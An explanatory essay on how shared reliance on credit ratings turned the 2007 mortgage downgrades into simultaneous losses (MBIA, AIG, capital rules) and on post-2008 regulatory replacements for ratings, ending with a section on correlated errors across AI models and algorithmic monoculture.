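Many traders thought the ABX index was too low. *ABX widening stokes credit fears* found most London traders confident that the rise in credit spreads was temporary. In GlobalCapital's *ABX Crumbles On Double Dose Of Bad News*, a trading head describes firms that had thought the index too low for months and had sold insurance on it. A sudden fall in the index looked like an opportunity to traders who expected house prices to recover soon, as many people did.

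They were right that the index could be misleading. *The ABX* (2008), an article in the Bank for International Settlements' quarterly review, attributes a sizeable part of the index's collapse after the summer of 2007 to falling appetite for risk and worries about liquidity. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) cites Stanton and Wallace's finding that no reasonable forecast of mortgage defaults could explain how low the AAA index fell during the crisis, and its own data show average losses on AAA RMBS of only 2.3% by the end of 2013. The AAA index therefore understated the risk in the spring of 2007 and overstated it later. But these findings concern prices after the summer, so they do little to justify ignoring the BBB indices in February.

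Disagreeing too early was also expensive. At the January price, an investor who insured $100 million of BBB− bonds paid almost $3.9 million a year until the rest of the market agreed. An investor who only avoided AAA CDOs gave up income that competitors were earning. The capital rules gave a bank with doubts no incentive to sell.

Holders could also keep valuing their bonds at old prices. Mortgage securities traded rarely, so funds often relied on dealers' estimates. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that these estimates were slow to follow the ABX index. In spring 2007, Goldman sent much lower valuations to two Bear Stearns hedge funds. One of the funds' managers disputed them and asked to use his own team's model, which implied smaller losses.

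In December 2006, after the index began to fall and the firm had a run of trading losses, Goldman's executives decided to reduce its exposure to subprime mortgages. Goldman sold what it could, packaged some of the rest into new CDOs, and bet that the index would fall further. Its president later testified that the firm had not bet against its clients and had lost money on residential mortgages over the two years of the crisis. But when a skeptic sells to buyers who rely on ratings, the bonds end up with the people least likely to question them. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS held more and more of the super senior tranches they could not sell.

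In principle, skeptics could have bet against AAA securities too, and driven down their price. But the AAA and AA indices had barely moved by the end of June 2007, although the lowest-rated tranches had lost almost half their value since January. The AAA index began to fall on July 10, the day the mass downgrades started, even though none of that day's downgrades affected an AAA or AA tranche.

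## How downgrades turned a shared error into simultaneous losses

On July 10, 2007, S&P put 612 subprime RMBS tranches on watch, a public warning that it might soon downgrade them, and Moody's downgraded 399. Larger rounds followed in October. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs on one day in January 2008. Staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put the eventual totals of downgraded securities at $2.5 trillion of RMBS and $564 billion of CDOs.

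Shared ratings had already led many institutions to buy the same bonds, and the downgrades made them react at the same time. Suppose 100 investors own a bond that has gone bad. If each decides independently when to sell, and the sales are spread over a year, about two sell in a typical week, and each can probably find a buyer. If a rule requires all 100 to sell when the bond loses its investment-grade rating, they all look for buyers on the day of the downgrade. Many of the investors who would normally buy from them are under the same rule.

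The Senate subcommittee concluded that the mass downgrades triggered the start of the crisis "more than any other single event". HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* quotes S&P's reply that its downgrades reflected the decline in credit quality and did not cause it. Downgrades did not make homeowners stop paying, but S&P's reply omits what a bond's owners had to do after a downgrade, even if the homeowners kept paying.

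### Capital requirements and forced sales

Under the 2001 capital rule, a downgrade from AAA to BB raised the capital a US bank needed for $10 billion of mortgage securities from $160 million to $1.6 billion. Even if the bank had received every payment due on the securities, it had to raise another $1.44 billion or shrink, unless it had capital to spare. Ordinary business loans required $8 of capital per $100, so the bank would have had to cut $18 billion of lending to free up $1.44 billion.

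Other investors had to sell. The Senate subcommittee found that the downgrades triggered sales of securities that had lost their investment-grade status. Forced sales also hurt investors who could keep their bonds, because a bank or fund that reports its holdings at market prices has to record a loss when someone else sells the same bond at a lower price. If the bank had borrowed against the bond, its lender could ask for more collateral.

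### MBIA and the bonds it insured

A bond insurer promises to make a bond's payments if the issuer doesn't, so an insured bond can have the insurer's rating when that is higher than its own. MBIA, the world's largest bond insurer, had insured CDOs as well as bonds issued by American cities. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that S&P cut MBIA's insurance company from AAA to AA in June 2008, and that Moody's cut it five notches, from Aaa to A2, two weeks later.

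Those cuts also lowered the ratings of bonds that had nothing to do with mortgages. The City of San Diego (2008) notified investors that some of its bonds had been downgraded because Moody's had cut the ratings of MBIA and another insurer, Ambac. A fund that owned bonds from 50 cities would have looked well diversified, but if MBIA had insured the bonds from 20 of those cities, they could all have lost their top rating on the same day.

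MBIA also ran an investment business. Its customers deposited money under guaranteed investment contracts, which promised a fixed return, and MBIA's insurance company guaranteed the payments. The contracts contained rating triggers, so after the Moody's downgrade MBIA expected to need $2.9 billion for customers who could now withdraw their money and about $4.5 billion of collateral for the rest. It had $15.2 billion of assets available to meet these demands.

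To prepare, MBIA sold $4.3 billion of investments by the end of June and lost $306 million on them, or about 7%. MBIA told analysts on a call that it would have avoided these losses if it could have held the investments to maturity. The sales reduced the share of corporate bonds, commercial mortgage securities and CDOs in the portfolio, while the share of RMBS hardly changed (MBIA, 2008). A firm that has to raise cash quickly sells what it can, so a mistake about home loans also put pressure on the prices of corporate bonds.

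MBIA met this round of demands fairly comfortably, and most of the $306 million had already appeared in its accounts as an unrealized loss. It reported a $1.7 billion profit that quarter, but that figure is a poor guide to the cost because it came mainly from an accounting rule that let the company value its own obligations lower when investors thought it less likely to meet them. The downgrade did lasting damage to MBIA's insurance business because customers had been paying for the AAA rating. The agencies said they had downgraded MBIA partly because its prospects for new business had worsened, and losing the rating made those prospects much worse.

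Another downgrade could activate the triggers again. In September, Moody's put MBIA's A2 rating under review. The Bond Buyer's *MBIA Says It Can Cover GIC Termination Payments* reported that a further cut of several notches could require up to $7.9 billion, and that MBIA had $8.1 billion of cash and government securities ready. Ambac estimated that its own investment-contract portfolio did not have enough assets to meet its collateral requirements.

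### AIG's models and its collateral

American International Group (AIG), an insurer with $1 trillion of assets, used statistical models as well as ratings to assess the CDOs it insured. Gary Gorton, an economist who later helped write the theory that debt works best when nobody examines it, developed the models. According to a press report reprinted as Crossing Wall Street's *The Fall of AIG*, they estimated the likelihood of default but not how much collateral AIG might have to hand over before any default, and AIG's executives knew this.

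AIG insured the CDOs through credit default swaps, contracts in which it collected a regular fee and promised to cover losses if a CDO defaulted. At the end of 2007, its swaps covered $78 billion of CDOs backed by mortgages and other assets. Most of the contracts required AIG to post collateral if the insured CDO's market value fell by more than a set threshold. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that the threshold for Goldman Sachs was 4% as long as AIG kept a rating in the AA range. The threshold for the French bank Société Générale was 8%, and it shrank if the rating of either AIG or the CDO fell too far.

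Suppose AIG had insured a $1 billion CDO and had to post collateral for any fall in the CDO's market value beyond a threshold of 8%. If the value fell by 30%, AIG would have to post $220 million. The remaining $80 million would in effect be a loan from the bank that had bought the protection. If a downgrade of AIG then reduced the threshold to zero, AIG would have to post the $80 million immediately, even if the CDO's value had not fallen further.

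By September 12, 2008, AIG's trading partners had demanded $23.4 billion of collateral and received $18.9 billion. On September 15, all three agencies cut AIG's rating below AA−, and the total demanded rose by $8.6 billion to $32 billion. McDonald and Paulson attribute the increase to the downgrade. But $5.5 billion of it came from Société Générale, which had $18.6 billion of contracts with AIG at the end of 2007. Removing an 8% threshold for posting collateral on that amount accounts for only about $1.5 billion, so other contract terms or lower valuations must explain the rest.

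Even with a perfect forecast of the CDOs' eventual losses, AIG would not have known how much cash it needed in a given week, because that also depended on the CDOs' market value and AIG's own credit rating. The people who ran the business called the investments "money good", meaning that they would eventually pay in full. AIG had no specialized committee for liquidity risk until 2007.

AIG had another problem that did not depend on rating triggers. Its life insurance companies lent out bonds in exchange for cash, which AIG then invested. By the end of 2007, about 65% of this money was in securities sensitive to house prices and mortgage defaults. Most of the loans lasted a month, after which borrowers could return the bonds for their cash. AIG's downgrades and losses frightened the borrowers, and on September 15 AIG had to return $5.2 billion to them. The bond lending business lost about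 $21 billion in 2008. Without the government rescue that began on September 16, eight of AIG's eleven largest life insurance subsidiaries would have ended the year with negative capital.

If AIG had failed, its partners' losses might have spread well beyond the unpaid collateral. By September 16, six banks were owed about $10 billion of the shortfall. McDonald and Paulson calculate that those banks would have had to sell $312 billion of assets to restore their previous ratios of equity to assets through sales alone. The banks might instead have absorbed the loss, which was less than 10% of equity at each bank, but other institutions did not know which banks were exposed or by how much.

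McDonald and Paulson show that AIG's assets were less sound than the common account of a cash shortage suggests. AIG lost $99.3 billion in 2008, more than the $96 billion of equity it had at the start of the year. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York paid about 47% of face value for most of the CDOs AIG had insured and later sold them at a modest gain, so the prices of late 2008 were probably too low. But the CDOs were still unsafe. By October 2014, write-downs had reached 12% of their original value, with about a third of the principal still outstanding.

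### How wrong the AAA ratings were

Ospina and Uhlig argue that the ratings of mortgage securities were much better than their reputation. Using monthly payment and loss records for RMBS without a government guarantee, they measured losses through 2013. AAA RMBS lost an average of 2.3% of their principal, and AAA subprime RMBS lost only 0.42%. Losses on all the RMBS came to less than $350 billion, or under 2.5% of a year's US output. Ospina and Uhlig think it will be hard to explain a worldwide recession with losses of that size.

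The worst-performing AAA RMBS were backed by Alt-A loans, which went to borrowers with better credit than subprime borrowers but often with missing paperwork. These securities lost 6.5% and accounted for $79 billion of the $95 billion that AAA holders lost. The cushions below the AAA tranches help explain this, because the agencies had demanded much larger ones for loans they knew to be risky than for loans they thought were fairly safe. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) reports average cushions of 23% for mostly subprime deals but only 6% for prime and Alt-A deals.

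The results look very different for CDOs, which Ospina and Uhlig leave out. They also depend on what is being measured.

| Measure | AAA RMBS | AAA CDO tranches |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tranches downgraded (Commission staff) | About 80% of those issued in 2006 | Over 90% |
| Share of tranches impaired (Commission staff) | Just under 10% of those issued in 2006 | 80% |
| Average share of principal lost | 2.3% (Ospina and Uhlig) | 55% for senior AAA, 80% for junior AAA (Cordell and colleagues) |

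Downgrade counts show how often the agencies changed their minds. Impairment counts give a tranche that loses 1% the same weight as one that loses everything. Principal losses show how much money the holders lost, though not what they would have lost by selling in 2008. The date of measurement also matters, because losses reach the AAA tranches last. By the end of 2013, according to Ospina and Uhlig, about 28% of AAA RMBS had suffered at least a small loss.

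When the agencies cut most AAA subprime RMBS from 2006 and 2007 to junk, they may have erred again, this time by being too pessimistic. Ospina and Uhlig find that AAA subprime RMBS issued from 2006 to 2008 had lost less than 0.7% on average by the end of 2013. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had used AAA subprime securities as an example of a bad bet, accepted that he might have chosen the wrong example. But a commenter on his post *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* objected that nobody knew in 2009 that losses would stop before reaching deep into the AAA tranches. House prices and the economy recovered in time, and a junk rating in 2009 might have been a reasonable response to the risk that they would not.

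Ospina and Uhlig compare a 2.3% loss on an AAA bond to what one might expect from BBB bonds. It is over 400 times Moody's ten-year benchmark of 0.0055%. They still describe the misrating as modest, because about 75% of AAA securities had little or no loss and the agencies had ranked the securities about right. The ranking is less impressive than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, the order of payment within a single deal almost guarantees that lower-rated tranches do worse.

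Comparing the losses directly with the benchmark is also unfair to the agencies, because the benchmark averages over good times and bad, while the losses come from one very bad period. A fairer test is to multiply the losses by the probability the agencies should have given such a crisis in advance. Nobody knows what that probability was, but 1% and 5% seem like reasonable guesses, and Lehman's analysts gave their "meltdown" scenario 5% in 2005. The table assumes that AAA securities would have lost nothing without a crisis.

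| AAA security | Average loss in the crisis | Expected loss if the chance of crisis was 1% | Expected loss if the chance was 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime RMBS | 0.42% | 0.004% | 0.02% |
| All RMBS | 2.3% | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Senior AAA CDO tranches | 55% | 0.55% | 2.75% |

On Moody's scale, an expected loss of up to 0.22% over ten years qualifies for AA, and 3.35% is typical of BBB−, the lowest investment grade. The RMBS therefore deserved AA on average, and subprime RMBS deserved AAA if the chance of a crisis was only 1%. The CDO tranches did not deserve AA whether that chance was 1% or 5%, and at 5% they barely deserved to be investment grade. This roughly agrees with Griffin and Tang's estimate of BBB on average. At that rating, the tranches would have been worth about 20% less.

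### Why the CDOs lost so much more

Cordell and colleagues identified 727 CDOs built mainly from mortgage and other asset-backed securities, with a total value of $641 billion. They estimated write-downs of $420 billion, or 65% of that total. Most of these write-downs had occurred by March 2011, and they estimated the rest from the value of the remaining assets. Write-downs were 84% for CDOs issued in 2007. Tranches rated below AAA lost more than 90% on average.

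The AAA tranches of a subprime RMBS, and those of a typical CDO built from BBB slices of RMBS, lost money only after losses had used up roughly a quarter of the deal. But the BBB slices were worthless once their mortgage pools had lost about 8%, and in early 2007 the usual forecast was that the pools would lose 3% to 5%. Pool losses had to reach five to eight times the forecast to affect the AAA tranches of a subprime RMBS, but only about twice the forecast to wipe out the whole CDO if its slices failed together.

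CDO write-downs came to $420 billion, more than the total loss on all the RMBS, although Ospina and Uhlig are mostly right to argue that CDOs only redistributed the losses on the RMBS they contained. The write-downs were larger partly because CDOs owned pieces of other CDOs, so the same loss could count more than once. Synthetic CDOs also let investors bet on bonds they did not own. Cordell and colleagues found that $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds became $140 billion of CDO collateral in this way. These bets only moved money from one investor to another, but a hedge fund's gains did not restore the capital of a bank on the losing side.

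According to the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the biggest losers were the banks that had kept the top tranches of CDOs they arranged, and guarantors such as AIG, Ambac and MBIA.

The 55% average for senior AAA tranches is much higher than the 12% write-down on the CDOs that AIG had insured. AIG decided at the end of 2005 to stop insuring new CDOs, apart from deals already under way, so it probably had fewer of the disastrous ones from 2006 and 2007. Cordell and colleagues also included expected losses that had not yet happened. Even so, the gap is too large to treat either number as typical of every AAA CDO.

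### How much damage came from the ratings themselves

For CDOs, the error in the ratings was enough to cause enormous losses, even without rules or contracts tied to ratings. An investor with no capital requirement, no minimum rating in its mandate and no collateral to post would still have lost more than half its money on an average senior AAA tranche. Gentler rating triggers would not have prevented the mortgage defaults behind these losses.

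For AAA RMBS, the rules and contracts probably did more damage than the credit losses. If $100 million of these securities fell from AAA to BB, a US bank needed another $14.4 million of capital. The average loss on $100 million of AAA RMBS by 2013 was $2.3 million, or $420,000 for subprime. It made sense to hold more capital in 2008, when the eventual losses were unknown. But the rule required only $1.6 million during the boom, when capital was easy to raise, and the other $14.4 million when it was scarce. Many owners also had to report losses based on market prices far below what the bonds eventually paid.

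Both bad CDOs and downgrades hurt AIG. By September 15, its partners had demanded $32 billion of collateral, including $23.4 billion before that day's downgrade. Much of that $23.4 billion reflected the falling value of bad CDOs, although earlier downgrades may have raised some of the demands and panic had pushed prices too low. The last downgrade left AIG less time to find the money. Even without that downgrade, AIG would have faced the run on its securities lending and a loss larger than its equity.

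MBIA is the clearest case of damage caused by contract terms. Triggers tied to its own rating required $7.4 billion in cash and collateral, while it raised its reserves for mortgage losses by only $25 million that quarter. But the reserve increase reflected MBIA's own view of its mortgage losses, and the agencies downgraded it partly because they thought those losses could get worse. Looser contracts would have let MBIA keep its investments and given AIG more time. They would have done little for UBS, because its 43% write-down on its super senior CDOs was smaller than the average loss that Cordell and colleagues later estimated for senior AAA tranches.

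## What replaced the ratings after 2008

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law responding to the crisis. Section 939A gave each federal agency a year to review every regulation that relied on credit ratings. The agency then had to remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" and substitute whatever standard it thought appropriate.

Regulators had been reluctant to remove ratings from their rules on their own. *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*, a law review article by Mollengarden, describes how the SEC asked the industry in 2003 whether it should do so. Moody's replied that the agencies could still serve investors if regulators stopped using ratings. But most respondents wanted the SEC to find an alternative first, and the SEC did not see one.

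The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) were softer. The Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, asked them to remove or replace references to ratings "wherever possible", but only once they had a safe alternative. It expected large banks to assess the credit risk of everything they held, but accepted that ratings reduce the work for smaller investors. G20 leaders endorsed the principles that November. A later progress report, summarized by Investment Executive, found that authorities needed to move faster and that alternatives were hard to find.

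Under one of the principles, a downgrade should not automatically trigger a large demand for collateral, as it had in the contracts that hurt AIG. Instead, the two sides should exchange frequent payments, ideally daily, as market prices change. This would have prevented a sudden jump in demands on the day of AIG's downgrade, but without the thresholds in its contracts, AIG would have had to find some of the cash earlier.

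The Board also wanted more large banks to calculate their capital from internal ratings, but warned that banks might inflate them. *Regulatory reform and risk-taking* (Becker and Opp, 2013) cites evidence that German banks did so under Basel II by reporting systematically overoptimistic estimates of credit risk. Banks that stop relying on an agency's ratings can still err in the same direction if optimistic estimates reduce the capital each of them must hold.

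### What regulators wrote instead

Mollengarden compares several federal rules before and after section 939A.

| Regulator and subject | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission: foreign banks that hold customers' money | Over $1 billion of capital, or one of the top two ratings | Over $1 billion of capital |
| Comptroller of the Currency: assets that foreign banks must keep on deposit | Investment grade | Issuer has "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments" |
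| National Credit Union Administration: checks on brokers | Reports of recognized agencies, among other sources | "External assessments of creditworthiness", among other sources |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency: bonds that its banks may buy | Investment grade | "Investment quality" |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC): short-term debt that foreign banks may pledge | One of the top two ratings | Same as before, seven years after the law |

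Under the Comptroller's rule, an issuer has adequate capacity to meet its financial commitments if its risk of default is low and it will probably repay in full and on time. This definition is nearly circular, and a bank looking for evidence that an issuer meets it would probably start with the issuer's credit rating.

The SEC took five years to rewrite its rule for money market funds. The old rule had limited them to debt with one of the top two short-term ratings, or unrated debt of similar quality. In 2014 the SEC proposed that issuers must have an "exceptionally strong capacity" to pay, and cited the rating agencies' definitions to illustrate the phrase. The final rule of 2015 instead requires a fund's directors to find that a security "presents minimal credit risks". It lists factors to consider, such as the issuer's finances and sources of cash, but does not define "minimal credit risks".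 Funds can still consult ratings, and the SEC expected them to watch for downgrades.

Bank regulators made a bigger change to the capital rules for mortgage securities by introducing formulas that don't use ratings. One of these, the simplified supervisory formula approach, starts with the capital a bank would need to hold against the underlying loans. It raises that amount if borrowers have fallen behind on payments, then sets the capital requirement for each tranche according to when that tranche absorbs losses.

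Suppose every borrower in a pool of ordinary home loans is up to date. A top tranche that takes losses only after they exceed 20% of the pool gets a risk weight of 20%, the same as an AAA tranche under the 2001 rule. For a tranche that absorbs losses between 5% and 8% of the pool, a bank needs about $31 million of capital per $100 million held, compared with $8 million under the 2001 rule if the tranche was rated BBB. If a bank combines many such tranches into a CDO, the top 80% of the CDO requires about $59 million per $100 million, compared with $1.6 million under the 2001 rule if it was rated AAA.

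The formula doesn't use a forecast of house prices, so it can't fail in the same way the agencies' ratings did. But it treats all ordinary home loans alike as long as the borrowers are paying. If such loans become riskier, every bank that uses the formula will hold too little capital at the same time.

### Reliance that the law did not remove

Partnoy (2017) found in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that many references to ratings remained. Federal statutes still required some highway and water projects to obtain investment-grade ratings from two agencies before they could borrow under government programs. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule that depended on a rating of BBB− or better. Section 939A did not apply to state law or to the Basel agreements, and a 2016 Basel document still tied the risk weights of some tranches to ratings.

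Investors also kept ratings in their own policies. West Virginia, Los Angeles County and the University of Miami set minimum ratings for various investments. In late 2015 CalPERS, the country's largest public pension fund, decided to accept only ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch for its bond program. According to an opinion piece in Open Banker, similar restrictions at state pension systems affect more than $1 trillion of assets.

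Partnoy describes reliance on ratings as "sticky", meaning hard to give up once a market is organized around them. He thinks bank and credit union regulators made the most progress because they gave institutions guidance on what to do instead. The FDIC, for example, lets banks consult ratings but expects them to consider and document other evidence, such as market measures of credit risk.

An investor whose policy sets a minimum rating may also do careful analysis, so the policy doesn't show how much the investor relies on ratings. Mollengarden cites a more direct test by Cornaggia and colleagues, who used a 2010 change in Moody's rating scale to show that municipal bond investors still relied on ratings. But that change came too early to show the effect of section 939A.

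Mollengarden argues that Congress chose the wrong remedy. If investors relied on ratings too much, some smaller amount of reliance was appropriate, but section 939A required federal agencies to remove every reference to ratings from their rules. Vague replacements could increase reliance, because a fund manager who has to convince an inspector that a bond carries "minimal credit risks" will want to point to something objective, such as a rating. The law also required agencies to seek uniform standards, which can push investors in the same direction much as ratings did.

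He also thinks the reforms rest on conflicting views of investors. Section 939A entrusts investors with more discretion, but other parts of the law are based on the assumption that they, like issuers, benefit from inflated ratings. The SEC acknowledged that a fund could ignore a mediocre rating to buy riskier debt.

These criticisms are persuasive about the reworded rules but less so about the bank capital formula. A downgrade no longer raises the capital a US bank needs under that formula, even if everyone at the bank still reads ratings. Mollengarden's broader claim that section 939A failed is hard to test, as he acknowledges. If investors' losses varied more in the next crisis, that would not prove they had judged credit more independently.

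### How insurance regulators replaced the ratings

US state insurance regulators, who set common capital rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), had begun a more complete replacement in 2009. According to the NAIC's *Structured Securities Project* (2024), the agencies had by then cut nearly 70% of the mortgage securities they had once rated AAA to junk. Under the existing rules, life insurers' capital requirements for mortgage securities would have risen from about $2 billion to more than $14 billion. The regulators therefore had reason to drop the ratings both because the original ones had been far too generous and because the new ones would have been very expensive for insurers.

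The NAIC hired Pimco, a large bond manager, to estimate losses on RMBS. A year later it hired the asset manager BlackRock to do the same for commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), bonds paid from loans on offices, shops and other business property. For each security, the firms estimated the loss of principal in five scenarios for the economy and property prices, and averaged the results, weighted by each scenario's probability. The NAIC chose and paid the firms, which removed the issuer-pays conflict.

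It also created a new conflict of interest, because Pimco and BlackRock invested in the kinds of securities they were assessing. They could have estimated low losses on bonds they planned to sell. Becker and Opp compared the estimates with the firms' holdings and later trades and found no evidence of this.

*Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) reports that BlackRock replaced Pimco in 2016 and so became the supplier of both sets of estimates. About two-thirds of insurers' RMBS had two ratings in 2009, and under the old rule the lower one would have counted. The new system was meant to end reliance on three rating agencies, but it used only one estimate for each security. After 2016, insurers' capital for these bonds depended on estimates from BlackRock alone.

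### Whether the new estimates were better

Becker and Opp tested how well the loss estimates and the ratings predicted defaults on RMBS over the next three years. A one-standard-deviation increase in Pimco's loss estimate went with a default rate 9 percentage points higher, after accounting for the rating. The same increase in the risk implied by the rating went with a default rate 26 points higher. For CMBS over two years, the figures were 7 points for BlackRock's estimates and 21 for ratings. They conclude that the estimates contained some useful information but were no better than ratings.

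The test favors the ratings somewhat, because it counts a security as in default if an agency has cut it to CCC or below. A low rating in 2009 may predict a still lower one in 2012 partly because the same agency made both judgments. When Becker and Opp used losses that had already occurred by 2012, Pimco's estimates did better than the ratings. They suspect this is because the estimates mostly reflected past losses and were too optimistic about future ones. The evidence suggests that the new estimates were not clearly better than the ratings, but it does not show that they were much worse.

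These results are also hard to reconcile with Partnoy's claim that ratings have little or no informational value. But Becker and Opp tested ratings from after the mass downgrades, when much of the damage was already visible, so their results don't show that the agencies had become better at rating new securities.

### Why capital requirements fell

The NAIC also changed its capital formula, and this mattered more than the change of supplier. Under the old formula, the rating set the requirement as a percentage of a bond's book value, meaning its value in the insurer's accounts. The new requirement was roughly

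book value − (face value − expected loss).

Becker and Opp give the example of a $100 bond with a 5% chance of paying nothing, which makes its expected loss $5. An insurer that carries the bond at $100 needs $5 of capital. If the insurer carries it at $95, the formula requires almost none, although the insurer still has a 5% chance of losing the whole $95. The formula covers the expected loss, but capital is mainly meant to cover losses worse than expected. The formula would be safe only for an insurer with many bonds that fail for unrelated reasons, which was a poor assumption for mortgage securities.

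Another of their examples helps separate the effect of the formula from that of the estimates. Suppose a life insurer holds a bond with a face value of $100, a book value of $50, an expected loss of $50 and a very low rating. Both the rating and the loss estimate indicate that the bond is in serious trouble. The old formula requires capital of 30% of book value, or $15, while the new one requires only its minimum of 0.4%, or 20 cents. If the NAIC had kept using ratings but subtracted the expected loss in the same way, the requirement would have fallen just as far.

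The estimates did have some effect. Pimco valued the average RMBS at about 15 cents on the dollar above its market price. A more cautious supplier of estimates could have partly offset the effect of the formula. If it had valued a bond at 40 cents on the dollar when the market price was 50, an insurer with the bond on its books at the market price would have needed about $10 of capital per $100 of face value.

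By 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for their mortgage securities, compared with $19.36 billion if the old system had continued. MetLife and the Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association together accounted for $3 billion of the reduction. The capital requirements had also become a worse guide to risk. More than 10% of the residential mortgage-backed securities in the new system's safest category defaulted within three years, compared with less than 1% of those that would have qualified under the old one.

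### What insurers bought and kept

Investment-grade bonds made up 92.5% of the new CMBS that insurers bought, by value, in the two years before the change and 47.0% in the two years after. For corporate bonds, which the reform did not affect, the share fell only slightly, from 91.3% to 89.1%. Insurers also bought a larger share of each risky CMBS issue, replacing other investors, so a riskier supply of new bonds may explain part of the change but probably not all of it. The shift was strongest among insurers with less capital to spare.

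The amounts were small at first because the market had not recovered. Banks issued $48 billion of CMBS in 2012, down from $229 billion in 2007. Becker and colleagues followed insurers until 2015 and found a bigger effect on the bonds insurers already owned. The junk-rated share of insurers' mortgage securities rose from 22% in 2009 to 34% in 2015, while the share for their other bonds stayed around 5%. Insurers had become much less likely to sell a mortgage security after a downgrade, because the downgrade no longer raised their capital requirement.

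This was partly what the reformers wanted, since forced sales had spread losses in the crisis. If insurers had sold their downgraded securities in 2009 and 2010, prices might have fallen further and some insurers might have failed. But as Becker and colleagues point out, the reform could have prevented those sales without lowering capital requirements for new purchases. Large life insurers gained the most from the reform, which could mean they influenced it, though they also owned many of the bonds.

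The new system, which used estimates from Pimco and BlackRock, also had thresholds. Life insurers were between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a mortgage security when it crossed into a category that required more capital, so they reacted to the estimates much as they had reacted to ratings.

### The agencies in 2025 and 2026

The big three agencies have lost little market share since the crisis. They supplied 98.8% of all ratings at the end of 2007 and 96.5% at the end of 2012, according to Carrier Management (2013). Jim Hamilton's blog (2020) summarizes the SEC's 2019 report, which put S&P at 49.5%, Moody's at 32.3% and Fitch at 13.5%, or 95.3% together. These figures count every outstanding rating, including old ones, so they change slowly even when smaller agencies win new business.

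Competition is stronger for new securitizations. *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q* (Bancroft, 2026) reports that Fitch rated the most mortgage securities without a government guarantee, and the most asset-backed securities, in the second quarter of 2026. Morningstar DBRS, one of the smaller agencies, gained share in the mortgage market. The crisis did no lasting harm to Moody's business. Partnoy put the company's market value at nearly $20 billion in January 2017, and Moody's (2026) reports that outside investors' shares alone were worth about $87 billion in June 2025.

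Insurers now also rely on ratings that most investors never see. They have invested heavily in private credit, meaning loans and bonds that lenders arrange privately instead of selling to the public. Many of these investments have private letter ratings, which the agencies' contracts prevent holders from sharing widely. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) calls these ratings critical for calculating insurers' capital requirements. Fewer investors can rely on a mistaken private rating, but outsiders are also less likely to notice the mistake.

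In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Bank for International Settlements had warned that private loan ratings might be "systemically" inflated. In March 2026, another article reported that the SEC had raised questions about an agency behind the private credit boom. Both articles appear in a list published by ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator. KBRA, a smaller agency that issues many private ratings, defends the practice in *Private and Public Ratings* (2026). It found that its private and public ratings were about equally stable, with scores of 96.1% and 96%. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because many of the AAA ratings on subprime securities were also stable until the summer of 2007.

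The law still bars some US regulators from relying on ratings, but state insurance regulators use them for most of the bonds that insurers hold. In *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), who work for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), describe a move from "blind reliance" to "informed reliance". They acknowledge that the NAIC accepts ratings from any recognized agency that applies, without checking the ratings' quality, and say that regulators are developing a way to check it.

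Regulators can also now set aside an individual rating. A regulator or an NAIC staff member first flags a rating that looks unreasonable. If a committee of NAIC experts agrees, insurers that own the security have 45 days to supply information, with a possible extension to 90. The staff then grade the security themselves. If their grade differs from the agency's by at least three notches, a group of state regulators hears from the insurer and votes on whether to set the rating aside.

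This gives supervisors a separate estimate to compare with the rating, which they lacked in 2007. The AAA CDOs that Griffin and Tang studied would easily have met the three-notch test, since the BBB they deserved on average is eight notches lower. But regulators expect to use the power only rarely, in the most egregious cases. The process also deals with one security at a time, while the agencies were rating thousands of RMBS a year before the crisis. To challenge those ratings, the NAIC's analysts would have needed a gloomier view of house prices than the agencies had. When regulators set a rating aside, the insurer can use another agency's rating if there is one, and in 2007 the other rating on an AAA CDO would often have been AAA too.

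## Whether AI models share errors and pass them on to their users

Investors before 2008 had three major rating agencies to choose from, while institutions that want AI advice can choose among many models. If those models made unrelated mistakes, institutions could avoid correlated judgment by using different ones. Researchers have tested models on forecasts, trades, exam questions and job applications, and found that the models' mistakes overlap a great deal. They know less about how far users adopt those mistakes.

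### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

The best-known theoretical result is in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, there are levels of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

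Separate rankings help because they give candidates a second look. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and a ranking becomes half as likely with each pair it puts in the wrong order. If the firms share one ranking, they hire the best two candidates 57% of the time. With separate rankings of the same accuracy, they do so 60% of the time, because the second firm sometimes catches a good candidate the first firm underrated. A slightly more accurate shared algorithm may not make up for losing this second look. Each firm adopts it anyway, because part of the harm falls on its rival, which has to choose from whoever is left after a more accurate first pick.

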